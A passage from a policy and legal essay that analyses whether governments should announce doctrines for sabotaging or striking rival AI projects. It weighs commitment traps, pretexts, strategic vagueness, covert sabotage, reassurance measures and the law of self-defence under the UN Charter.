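Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described a related danger in *The Commitment Trap* (2000). American officials had hinted that the United States might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The hints might deter some attackers, but if one attacked anyway, the president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's reputation for keeping its word. The threat would then cause a nuclear strike that the president might otherwise have rejected. Sagan thought the extra deterrence too small to justify the risk, because American conventional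 forces could already punish such an attack severely.

The effect is easy to add to the earlier arithmetic, in which a government strikes when pB > C + R. Here p is its confidence that the rival has crossed the line, B the benefit of stopping a real crossing, C the cost of the operation and R the cost of reprisals. A public threat adds a cost K for doing nothing. The government now strikes when

pB + K > C + R, or p > (C + R − K) / B.

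With the earlier values (B = 10, C = 2, R = 4), a K of 2 lowers the required confidence from 60% to 40%. Suppose that early planning also cuts C to 1, and that having a legal reason ready softens other countries' reactions enough to cut R to 3. The government will then strike if it is at least 20% sure. Each change is small, but together they cut the required confidence to a third of what it was.

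K also depends on what the public believes, which may differ from what the government knows. A newspaper might report that a Chinese laboratory has handed its research over to AI systems, while American analysts think the story has a 30% chance of being true. The president could wait if there were no doctrine, but an announced one would force the president to explain why the United States hasn't acted, perhaps without being able to reveal the secret intelligence that casts doubt on the story.

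Leaders can still avoid an attack after announcing a red line. In August 2012 Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line, and a year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Members of the administration argued that American credibility required air strikes. Obama prepared them, then accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. A timely offer to open a suspect datacenter to inspectors might give a future president a similar way out.

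Supporters of a doctrine can reply that K makes the threat believable, and so may prevent a state from crossing the line at all. Sagan's question of how much deterrence a public threat adds then applies to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that any state that bids for dominance already faces the danger of sabotage. If so, most of the deterrence exists without an announcement, and announcing a doctrine adds K. The announcement could still help by showing states where the line is, though it would help much less if the line were unclear.

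### When other states make the same claim

In 2004 the UN's High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of former statesmen and diplomats, concluded that a state may not use force against a danger that is not yet imminent without asking the Security Council, however good its evidence. They wrote that in a world full of perceived threats, the risk to the global order was too great, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

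If two states claim a right to disable each other's AI projects, there are two possible pairings of attacker and target, and with ten states there are ninety. Many states could plausibly claim this right, since other states borrowed earlier doctrines of prevention.

The United States would have a lot to lose from a general right of this kind, because its companies are ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the gains they expect from AI-led research. A foreign ministry that adopted an American doctrine against recursion could begin by citing those statements as evidence. A state with no advanced AI would risk least, because it would have no project for others to attack under the same doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might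 prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Stokes also argues that taking China's AGI technology would be justified "legally and normatively" because China allegedly has a history of stealing American intellectual property. As soon as an American agency acted on this advice, China could use the same reasoning to justify taking American technology.

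The Chinese response in September 2026 is a small test of how fast such claims spread. Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, called on Chinese think tanks to publish proposals to match Stokes's. Hu's list of targets began with American bases and American-owned datacenters in the Asia-Pacific, and Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. All of this was for retaliation after an American strike, so Hu had copied Stokes's choice of target but not the claim that a state may strike first.

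Other Chinese commentators rejected the premise. The article on 中华网, which first appeared on the news site Guancha, accused Stokes of turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It conceded that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but argued that openly discussing such strikes still poisons the atmosphere. In 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, objected that some Americans want to contain AGI like a nuclear weapon, when it is closer to the internet, a foundation for almost all future technology. If Peng is right, China could hardly distinguish a threat against AGI from a threat against its whole economy, which is a serious problem for anyone drafting a doctrine.

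The Chinese government seems not to have responded publicly to either the CNAS report or MAIM. It came closest on 14 September, when a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to slow down frontier development, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading threat narratives only disrupts global AI governance and is in nobody's interest (中国军网's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*). Scholars have been milder still. CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues in general terms that some of the worst AI risks cross borders and that China and the United States should discuss AI safety at their high-level meetings.

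The evidence of copying is thin, since the only call for a matching document came from a retired editor, and Hu observed that officials in neither country discuss such a showdown in public. But Stokes speaks for a think tank, and a Chinese government could ignore the report much more easily than an official American declaration.

### Pretexts

A government may also want to attack for reasons it would rather not give. Iran's strikes on Amazon may be an example. Legal researchers at Just Security, quoted in the Cobb County Courier, pointed out that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on Defense Department bases. Moving such data to the Gulf would require special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. The military reason Iran gave for the strikes may therefore have been false, or a guess.

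An AI doctrine could provide better cover than that. Whether a laboratory has let AI systems take over its research is a technical question, and most of the evidence would be secret. A strike might also destroy much of that evidence, since the logs could be in the same building as the chips. The attacker could claim that AI systems had been running the research until the strike stopped them, and the target would struggle to prove otherwise. Friendly governments that preferred to stay out of the quarrel could accept the published reason without investigating it.

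Even so, this is probably the weakest part of the critics' case. Governments have never lacked pretexts, and all of them can already claim self-defence. The commitment trap is also weaker where this danger is greater. A precise trigger is difficult to invoke falsely, but it puts pressure on a government to act when a rival does cross the line. A vague trigger lets a leader justify attacking almost anything, but also lets the leader deny that anyone has crossed the line. The worst combination is a precise trigger with a loose standard of evidence, such as "reason to believe". The public would then expect action as soon as it heard that a rival had started autonomous research, while the government alone decided whether the rival had.

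### Coercion, self-defence and the forecast of easier justification

In their RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers that it is the pursuit of total dominance that is unilateral and coercive, and that this pursuit can be considered an act of war, while the threat of sabotage is an effort to keep some balance of power.

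The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Coercion is a method of making people give something up by threatening to harm them, while self-defence is a justification. A shopkeeper who points a gun at a robber is coercing the robber in self-defence, so the RAND critics could be right about the method even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the justification. The charge that sabotage would be unilateral is more damaging, because one state would decide on its own that its rival was bidding for dominance and that only sabotage would stop it. Replying that the rival is also acting unilaterally doesn't solve this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja give a better answer elsewhere in the same article, recommending multilateral discussion of red lines and shared verification, but they add that minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaty.

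The self-defence claim depends on whether a state wrongs its rivals by gaining the power to dominate them, before it has done anything with that power. Hendrycks and Khoja reason that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully, and so expect powerful states to regard a rival's sole access as an imminent threat to their existence. This is quite plausible as a description of how governments would feel, but as a justification for attack it treats capability as if it were intention. By the same reasoning, between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union could have claimed a right to sabotage American bomb factories, and the United States a right to destroy Soviet ones before they produced anything.

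The danger of losing control of an AI system gives would-be attackers a stronger argument. A runaway system could harm allies and bystanders as well as enemies, whatever its makers intended, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason for alarm. But the argument applies to American projects as well as foreign ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. As security experts grasp the implications, they expect norms to move towards more vigilance about the creation of superintelligence and more acceptance of efforts to disrupt it. Once that has happened, they write, "it will not be difficult" for governments to justify sabotage to other countries and to their own citizens. They mean this as reassurance, since critics had suggested that a saboteur would look like an aggressor, but it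 also describes the licensing effect. If an attack has milder diplomatic consequences, R falls in the arithmetic above, and every government needs less confidence before it strikes.

Their prediction is that vigilance and acceptance of strikes will both increase, and the risk of attack depends heavily on whether the two happen together. In the earlier example of two invented rivals, the chance of an attack was 0.11 without a doctrine. Suppose the new vigilance cuts the chance of a crossing from 0.5 to 0.3, while the new acceptance raises the chance of a strike on a crossing from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose it also raises the chance of a strike on a false alarm from 0.02 to 0.1, because mistakes have become easier to excuse. The chance of an attack is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. The chance of an attack on a developer that stayed behind the line rises proportionally more, from 0.01 to 0.07.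 Other governments could keep that chance low by demanding proof before they accepted a justification, but if justification "will not be difficult", they presumably won't demand much.

Governments may accept the sabotage of dangerous AI projects before they accept that building superintelligence is itself an escalation. They give up nothing by accepting the first idea as long as the projects are foreign, but accepting the second would require them to restrain their own laboratories. The comparison with mutual assured destruction doesn't help here, because that doctrine only required the world to get used to a threat, while MAIM would require it to get used to attacks.

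In September 2026 the shift had hardly begun, at least for bombing. Stokes admitted that strikes on datacenters could lead to all-out war between the two countries, and William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless (蕃新聞). Cyberattacks may be accepted sooner. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A great power that declared a legal right to carry out such attacks would do more than any think-tank report to bring about the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and would do so before anyone had agreed on what proof an attacker must show.

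## The case for staying silent or vague

A government that doesn't want to set such a precedent can keep its plans secret, or announce them too vaguely to commit itself to much. Several arguments support doing so, but some of them conflict.

### Leaving the line unclear

MAIM has a named trigger, the intelligence recursion, but Hendrycks and Khoja deny that it needs an exact one. Their AI Frontiers reply treats a precise red line as one of several ways to influence a rival's view of the risks. Another is strategic ambiguity, in which a state makes clear that it may respond but leaves open what would provoke it or what it would do. They cite American generals who have indicated that the United States would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the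 American power grid. They also point out that laws often rely on words such as "reasonable", which constrain people without an exact definition.

Vagueness can deter more than clarity does. Suppose a developer chooses how far to push towards fully autonomous research, from d = 0 to d = 1, and that the research is worth 10d if nobody attacks. If a rival credibly promises to strike only beyond d = 0.5, the developer goes to 0.5 and gets 5. Now suppose the developer knows only that the line is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with every position equally likely. Within that range its expected return is

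10d(1 − F) − LF, where F = (d − 0.3) / 0.4.

F is the chance of a strike, and L is what the developer loses in a strike besides the research. With L = 5, every step past 0.3 lowers the return, so the developer stops at 0.3.

Vagueness works less well if the developer loses only its research in a strike (L = 0), as the RAND critics of MAIM believe. The developer then does best at d = 0.35, where it runs a one-in-eight risk of attack. It still holds back more than it would have under the clear line, but the clear line would have produced no attacks.

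Vagueness also reduces what a developer can gain by obeying. If a secret crossing would earn it 10 and being caught and struck would leave it with nothing (L = 0), a developer that can safely earn 5 will hold back when it expects at least a 50% chance of being caught and struck. A developer that can safely earn only 3 will hold back only when it expects at least a 70% chance.

The power grid example doesn't show this drawback. A foreign government gives up nothing useful by staying far from blacking out American cities, but AI research is valuable right up to the line. A recursion also may not be obvious to everybody, as a blackout would be.

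The legal comparison is weaker still. A standard like "reasonable care" constrains drivers because a judge with no stake in the dispute applies it, and past rulings give other drivers some idea of what to expect. Under a vague doctrine, the state that wants to strike would interpret its own words, so the vagueness that makes developers cautious would not restrain that state or protect a developer that has behaved well.

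Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits. They think a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to shape expectations, and they want detailed talks to clarify how each side would respond to particular developments. Regular talks could partly substitute for past rulings, though a government that benefits from vagueness has little reason to clarify its position.

A state could keep much of the advantage by being exact about what it will leave alone and vague about everything else. In the model, suppose the rival promises never to strike below 0.5 but doesn't say where between 0.5 and 0.7 it would start to strike. The developer then stops at 0.5 even if L = 0, because the risk rises too steeply beyond that point. The rival gives up only the freedom to attack projects it had no good reason to attack. The draft treaty partly follows this approach in its assurance for monitored chips,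 but it combines that assurance with the loose permission in Article XII.

### Sabotage that nobody admits

The argument for complete silence is that it can help keep a conflict from escalating after an attack. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments often hide military operations to keep a conflict limited, and that their enemies sometimes help them do it. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American officials knew, but they also kept it from the public because publicity might have brought demands for a wider war.

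The same could happen with AI. If an intruder corrupts a training run in China, Chinese leaders can call it a technical fault and need not retaliate, even if they know it was sabotage. Israel's silence about its 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor similarly allowed Syria to avoid retaliating. If the attacker published its legal grounds, as Article XII would require, Chinese leaders could no longer blame a fault and would have to answer a public humiliation.

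But secrecy also makes it easier to attack. In the earlier arithmetic, a government had to be 60% sure that the rival had crossed the line before it struck. If secrecy means that it suffers reprisals only one time in four, their expected cost falls from 4 to 1 and the required confidence falls to 30%. Critics fear that a published legal justification would lower the threshold in this way, but secrecy can lower it without one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems can now break into hardened simulated networks unaided, so covert operations should also become easier. If that reduces the cost of the operation from 2 to 1, the required confidence falls to 20%.

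Secret sabotage would therefore probably be more frequent than open sabotage but less dangerous each time. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if most of the sabotage stays secret.

Developers also can't learn a rule from anonymous sabotage. A laboratory whose training run fails may spend a month looking for a bug. If it suspects sabotage, it still has to guess which part of its research somebody objected to. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early attacks can serve as a message that a developer has crossed a line, but an anonymous attack doesn't show where the line is. It therefore discourages large AI projects in general, including those the attacker would have tolerated. The attacker could privately tell the target's leaders where the line is while both sides kept quiet in public, but other governments would learn nothing and couldn't object if the evidence behind the attack was bad.

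Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe that pressing ahead would lead to sabotage or war. They warn that, as in nuclear crises, there is always someone who doesn't get the message. If no government has announced the threat, none of the decision-makers will have been told about it.

A policy of silence also depends on covert sabotage continuing to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and that better surveillance might expose saboteurs. They note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe and precisely targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If covert methods fail, only missiles are left. In their example, a government wrongly concludes that a particular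 datacenter is training a rival's most advanced system, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work, and considers firing on it.

A government hit by a missile strike could not pass it off as a technical fault, so it could not use secrecy to avoid retaliating. If the attacker had stayed silent about its doctrine, the target would also be learning the attacker's conditions for a strike for the first time. Silence is therefore safest while AI helps intruders more than defenders, because attackers can then rely on covert sabotage instead of missiles. No one knows how long intruders will keep that advantage.

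### How much time a strike would buy

If a strike could not do lasting damage, the wording of a doctrine would matter much less. A country that is adding AI chips quickly also replaces lost ones quickly. If its computing power multiplies by g every year, destroying a fraction f of it causes a delay of

ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g years.

With g = 3, destroying half of the country's chips would set it back by less than eight months, and destroying 90% by about two years. This assumes that new chips keep arriving at the old rate.

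The government could also give the surviving chips to its leading laboratory. Suppose the laboratory had 30% of the country's chips before the attack and gets 90% of those that survive. If the strike destroys half of all chips, the laboratory ends up with 45% of the original stock, so the strike leaves the most dangerous project better equipped. Even if the strike destroys 90% of all chips, the laboratory is only about 13 months behind. This response is plausible, since Delaney, in an IAPS paper, expects the American government to take a more active role in AI if China starts sabotaging American projects.

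An attacker could delay a project longer by bombing chip factories, which are much rarer than datacenters. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, so bombing the factories could start a war over the island. It would also cause less delay once the developer had installed the chips it needed. The attacker could instead keep bombing datacenters as they opened, but that would turn a limited operation into a permanent campaign. An attacker that had announced it would stop when a particular training run ended could not do this without breaking its own doctrine.

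Strikes would accomplish most early on, when the rival had few chips and its research had produced little evidence of danger. Even a carefully worded doctrine would therefore face a tradeoff. A strict standard of evidence would tend to permit a strike only after most of its value had gone, while a loose one would let a state strike in time to make a difference but make it more likely to hit a harmless project.

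*Against racing to AGI* correctly argues that sabotage would slow AI progress but not stop it, because better algorithms and hardware don't depend on particular datacenters. That is a reason to doubt MAIM as a lasting arrangement, but governments might still try sabotage. One that is a year behind might want just one more year, and a leader who overestimates what bombing can do may order it anyway.

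### What pushes governments towards preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) use four variables to judge when AGI might lead to war: the effectiveness of an attack, the kind of shift in power that a government expects, the cost of preventing that shift, and how far the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extortion by a rival that has become stronger. RAND also published the study, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

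Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, there is less pressure to go to war, because a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Clark (2025) says more bluntly in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, that the danger depends on whether national leaders believe in powerful AI.

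Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when the aim is to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is to prevent one. This fits poorly with MAIM, which is mostly about worried rivals holding back a state that is bidding for dominance. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have the most to lose if a second state got it. It could adopt a doctrine that others had written to preserve the balance of power and use it to keep its lead, perhaps by citing the danger that a less careful rival would lose control of its AI.

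Publishing a doctrine would mainly affect how other governments react to an attack. It would not change how fast AI shifts power or how well bombs work, but it could change what leaders believe about AI. A government can hardly explain why it would bomb a datacenter without arguing that the research inside could give its owner overwhelming power. Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that leaders who accept this argument are the most tempted to attack. Yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM can't work unless leaders accept something like this argument, so the threat of sabotage would rely on a belief that makes war more likely.

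Clark sees the same problem in telling policymakers about powerful AI at all. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many of them will probably dismiss it as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence. That may reduce the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead them to underestimate the risk of rogue AI. This is a weak argument for saying nothing, since a single convincing demonstration could end their complacency. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is already ending. They write that many American security analysts understand the stakes, and they assume Chinese analysts are just as alert.

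Burdette and Demelash propose making an attack less worthwhile by dispersing and hardening datacenters and building spare ones. This partly answers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fear that strong cybersecurity would leave missiles as the only means of attack, because missiles would accomplish less too if no single site were critical. But it would also make the projects harder to sabotage, and MAIM and the draft treaty require the opposite.

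### Reassurance instead of a threat

Some of the pressure for preventive attack comes from fear of what a rival would do with its new power. Mazarr's mutual pledges are meant to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what the United States could add to a promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

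The promise is hard to make credible because it has to hold after the United States has become dominant. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive American government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting its dominance. That gain could be enormous, and penalties that look severe now might look trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI. Officials and their aims also change. Making a large sacrifice in advance to prove good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive government would gladly make it too if that let it reach dominance in peace.

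In the nearer term, Patell and Guest propose regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and requiring respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. They would also strengthen Congress's control over war and covert action. A president must normally notify the intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" can notify only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest firm deadlines for telling Congress and, where a covert action amounts to a use of force, notice to more committees. But an operation is harder to keep secret when more people in Congress know about it, so a government could not easily combine this reform with a policy of sabotage it does not admit.

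Patell and Guest's more speculative measures would impose a material penalty or make aggression technically difficult. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack. Or it could arrange for some of its own military or financial systems to shut down automatically if it struck first, much as UN sanctions on Iran were designed to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. They admit that each measure has serious problems. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force or build unrestricted weapons in secret, and an enemy might trick the automatic system into shutting down American defences.

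Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is uncertain. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that AI can give a state overwhelming power, that the United States will get there, and that it will use that power aggressively. Suppose the rival rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 10, so that it attacks if it thinks domination is more than 10% likely. If it gives each of the three steps a 50% chance, the chance of domination is 12.5%, and it attacks. If American restraint cuts the chance of aggression to 25%, the chance of domination falls to about 6%, and it doesn't. But a rival that was certain of the first two steps would have to put the chance of American aggression below 10%, and Patell and Guest doubt that their ordinary measures could provide that much reassurance.

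Patell and Guest also suggest a policy of never striking first. A first strike here means an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, so the policy would not necessarily forbid a raid on one datacenter. The United States could in theory announce it alongside a doctrine for sabotaging AI projects, but China would have good reason to doubt the restraint of a government that had just published its grounds for attacking Chinese laboratories. A promise not to dominate other countries also would not help against a system its makers could not control, so even a restrained United States would have to decide what to do about a dangerous project abroad.

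## Whether international law could support such a doctrine

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits a government from using force to stop a dangerous project abroad unless the target state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the government is acting in self-defence against an armed attack. Action that falls short of force needs none of these justifications, though other rules may still apply. The legal case for a declared doctrine therefore depends on which level of escalation the doctrine is supposed to justify.

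### Spying and planted malware

Spying is the mildest action such a doctrine might cover. No general treaty bans it in peacetime, although states jail the foreign spies they catch, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law forbids it. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* cites one scholar who concludes that international law prohibits most peacetime espionage and another who thinks that cyber espionage across a border violates sovereignty. But the Pentagon's general counsel argued in 2020 that an infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace does not always break international law.

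Lubin finds that the UN Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law provide only limited regulation of how states prepare for war, whether by developing arms, positioning forces, gathering intelligence or training. A state that wanted to be able to disable a rival's datacenter might hide malware in the cooling system and leave it dormant for years. Lubin notes that such "prepositioning" can be called a breach of sovereignty, but states do not agree on what sovereignty forbids in cyberspace. One government could therefore build an AI project while another prepared to sabotage it, without either clearly breaking a rule.

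### Sabotage short of force

In *Attacking Big Data*, a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which China trains its AI. They thought this would probably not amount to force, so the question of self-defence would not arise.

The operation would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argued that coercion depends on the intended outcome. Corrupting the data might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative. They concluded that a carefully designed operation might not break any rule, but said they were not advocating one.

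That conclusion fits a saboteur who merely wants China's models to turn out worse, but MAIM also involves a demand. Under a declared doctrine, State A tells State B that sabotage will follow if B hands its research over to AI systems, and will stop if B gives that up. Demanding that B change how it runs its own research, under threat of harm, looks very much like coercion. Explaining the sabotage might therefore make an otherwise lawful corruption of a dataset unlawful. Supporters of a doctrine value the published condition because it lets a developer avoid attack, but the condition is also the best evidence against the saboteur.

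Supporters of such a doctrine could argue that no state is entitled to decide alone whether to run an experiment that might endanger everyone. If other governments came to accept this, the rule against intervention would no longer protect such research. At present, governments have accepted hardly any limits on AI research that would support this argument.

Corn and Jensen's conclusion also relies on a view of sovereignty that is more common in Washington than elsewhere. France holds that a foreign state's cyber operation breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory, even without coercion. France would therefore consider quiet sabotage of a French datacenter unlawful, whatever the saboteur's purpose.

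### Burnt chips and bombed buildings

Lawyers decide whether a cyberattack is a use of force mainly by its effects, not by whether the attacker admits to it. Corrupting a training run's data, locking its operators out for two weeks, and shutting off the cooling so that thousands of chips burn out might all delay the model equally. Most lawyers would call burning out the chips a use of force, since a bomb could have done the same damage, but would disagree about the lockout. There is little precedent. Corn and Jensen observe that many people consider the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges a use of force, but that no state has said so.

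Whether sabotage counts as a use of force also affects the target's right to respond militarily. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, limited the right of self-defence to the gravest uses of force, while the United States maintains that any unlawful use of force can trigger it. If American malware burned out a Chinese chip cluster, China could cite the US interpretation to justify a military response.

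Bombing is undoubtedly a use of force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* places the destruction of datacenters and chip supply chains at the extreme end of the ladder, and some of those targets would be in countries outside the dispute. A laboratory can rent computing power in the Gulf, and the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands. An attack on either place would be a use of force against a state that had attacked nobody.

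Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters in March 2026 prompted lawyers to write about datacenters as targets, including Moffet and Travers (2026) in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. One lawyer told The Intercept that, on the dominant view, an entire facility can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. But this law governs how states fight once a war exists, so the drafter of a sabotage doctrine could not use it to justify starting one, even though a datacenter full of military data may be a fair target during a war. According to an analysis in Just Security, Iran's bombardment itself started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and whether a state may lawfully resort to force is a separate question from whether its targets are lawful.

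A state therefore needs to claim self-defence only for operations that destroy things. The claim is unnecessary for spying and most quiet sabotage, and it could backfire, because a government that invokes Article 51 to explain a corrupted dataset comes close to admitting that it used force. Article XII of the draft treaty runs this risk by putting cyber sabotage and military strikes under one claim of self-defence. For destructive operations, where a state does need the claim, it must still meet the requirement of an armed attack.

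### What counts as an imminent attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally and conclude that a state may never strike first. Others think that an older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter, and they derive its limits from the Caroline affair, a dispute over Britain's destruction of an American steamboat in 1837.

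In December 1837 the ship *Caroline* was carrying men and supplies from American sympathisers to Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States at night, drove off the crew, set it on fire and sent it over the falls. One American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate, and that its men had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted the standard and argued that it had met it. A century later the Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words when it rejected Germany's plea that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

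Sabotage of a research project fails this test almost by definition. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the worry that an intelligence recursion might be over within days. They cite projections of months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That makes their strategy more practical but weakens their claim of self-defence, since a government with months of warning has time to deliberate and a choice of means. In the abstract of the original MAIM paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the response "preventive sabotage", a more accurate description that also weakens the legal case.

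Oakley (2020) argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that lawyers have misread the *Caroline* letters. Oakley was writing about the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which critics had attacked because they thought the threat was not imminent. Oakley treats imminence as one relevant factor, and whether a response is necessary as the key one. This is probably the most helpful theory for a defender of sabotage. If State A can disable a project only before it is finished, a rule that makes A wait for the attack leaves it unable to defend itself.

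Necessity would also require State A to show, before sending aircraft, that inspections, sanctions and covert cyber sabotage could not remove the threat. The force must be a necessary response to an attack, so A must still have good reason to believe that one is coming.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test of imminence in sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The test has five factors, and the American and British governments later adopted much the same list. The factors give a mixed result when applied to a rival state that has begun fully autonomous AI research.

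| Bethlehem's factor | How far a recursion meets it |
|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | Poorly, since an attack could come only after the research had succeeded |
| Probability of an attack | Poorly, since the research must succeed, the system must obey and the government must choose to attack |
| Whether the attack would continue a pattern of armed activity | Not at all between the United States and China |
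| Likely scale of the harm | Very well, if the system would let its owner disarm a rival |
| Whether a later and less harmful chance to act is likely | Well, if the project is about to move out of reach, but poorly while quiet sabotage still works |

The factors that favour a strike concern how severe an attack would be and how hard it would be to stop later, while those that count against it concern whether anyone will attack. A government should not combine them by multiplying severity by probability, because a remote danger could then justify force more strongly than a near-certain attack. For example, a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100 million people gives 1,000,000 expected deaths, while a 95% chance of a border raid that kills 1,000 gives 950. By this measure, the case for force is about a thousand times stronger against the remote danger than against the raid. The same reasoning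 would justify force against almost any nuclear arsenal, including State A's.

Bethlehem does not weight the factors on his list. Akande and Liefländer (2017), in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense*, a reply to Bethlehem, remark that the exact content of all three concepts remains somewhat unclear. A determined legal adviser could exploit that, but would lack the kind of evidence lawyers have used in the nearest comparable case. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, applies Bethlehem's factors to argue that Israel could treat an Iranian nuclear warhead as an imminent threat, citing Iran's earlier use of ballistic missiles and its leaders' declared intentions. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of record towards the other. If a government announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm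 its enemies, the argument for treating its AI project as an imminent threat would become much stronger.

The Charter does not use the phrase "act of war", which Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for dominance can be considered. Its test is an armed attack, and building a weapon isn't one. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Some governments later relied on that passage when the court considered whether nuclear weapons were lawful (International Court of Justice, 1996). Others replied that it covered only possession, but possession is the issue here. A state that has accepted no such limits may build even a weapon that would overturn the balance of power.

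Corn and Jensen reach the same conclusion about AI. They judge China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, or as a use of force at all. Recursive self-improvement would be far more alarming than the ordinary research and large datasets they had in mind, because of the harm it could cause. But there may be no better evidence that anyone intends to cause that harm.

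### When survival is at stake

In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice considered the General Assembly's question of whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court could not say whether using them would be lawful or unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake. MAIM's defenders present a rival's superintelligence as a threat to a state's existence, so a government lawyer might well start with this passage.

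The passage helps such a lawyer less than it appears to. The judges were considering which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, and they expressly tied the right of survival to Article 51. Their reasoning does not change when self-defence begins. They also declined to decide the question, and only by a tie-breaking vote. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* explains that the bench was one judge short and the president voted a second time to break the tie. Advisory opinions are also not binding.

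The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons could be more useful to the target of a strike than to the attacker. A state whose datacenters have been bombed has clearly suffered an armed attack. If it believed that losing them would leave it at the mercy of an attacker with its own superintelligence project, it could argue that its survival was at stake. The court left open whether a state in that position could lawfully respond with nuclear weapons.

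### The announcement itself

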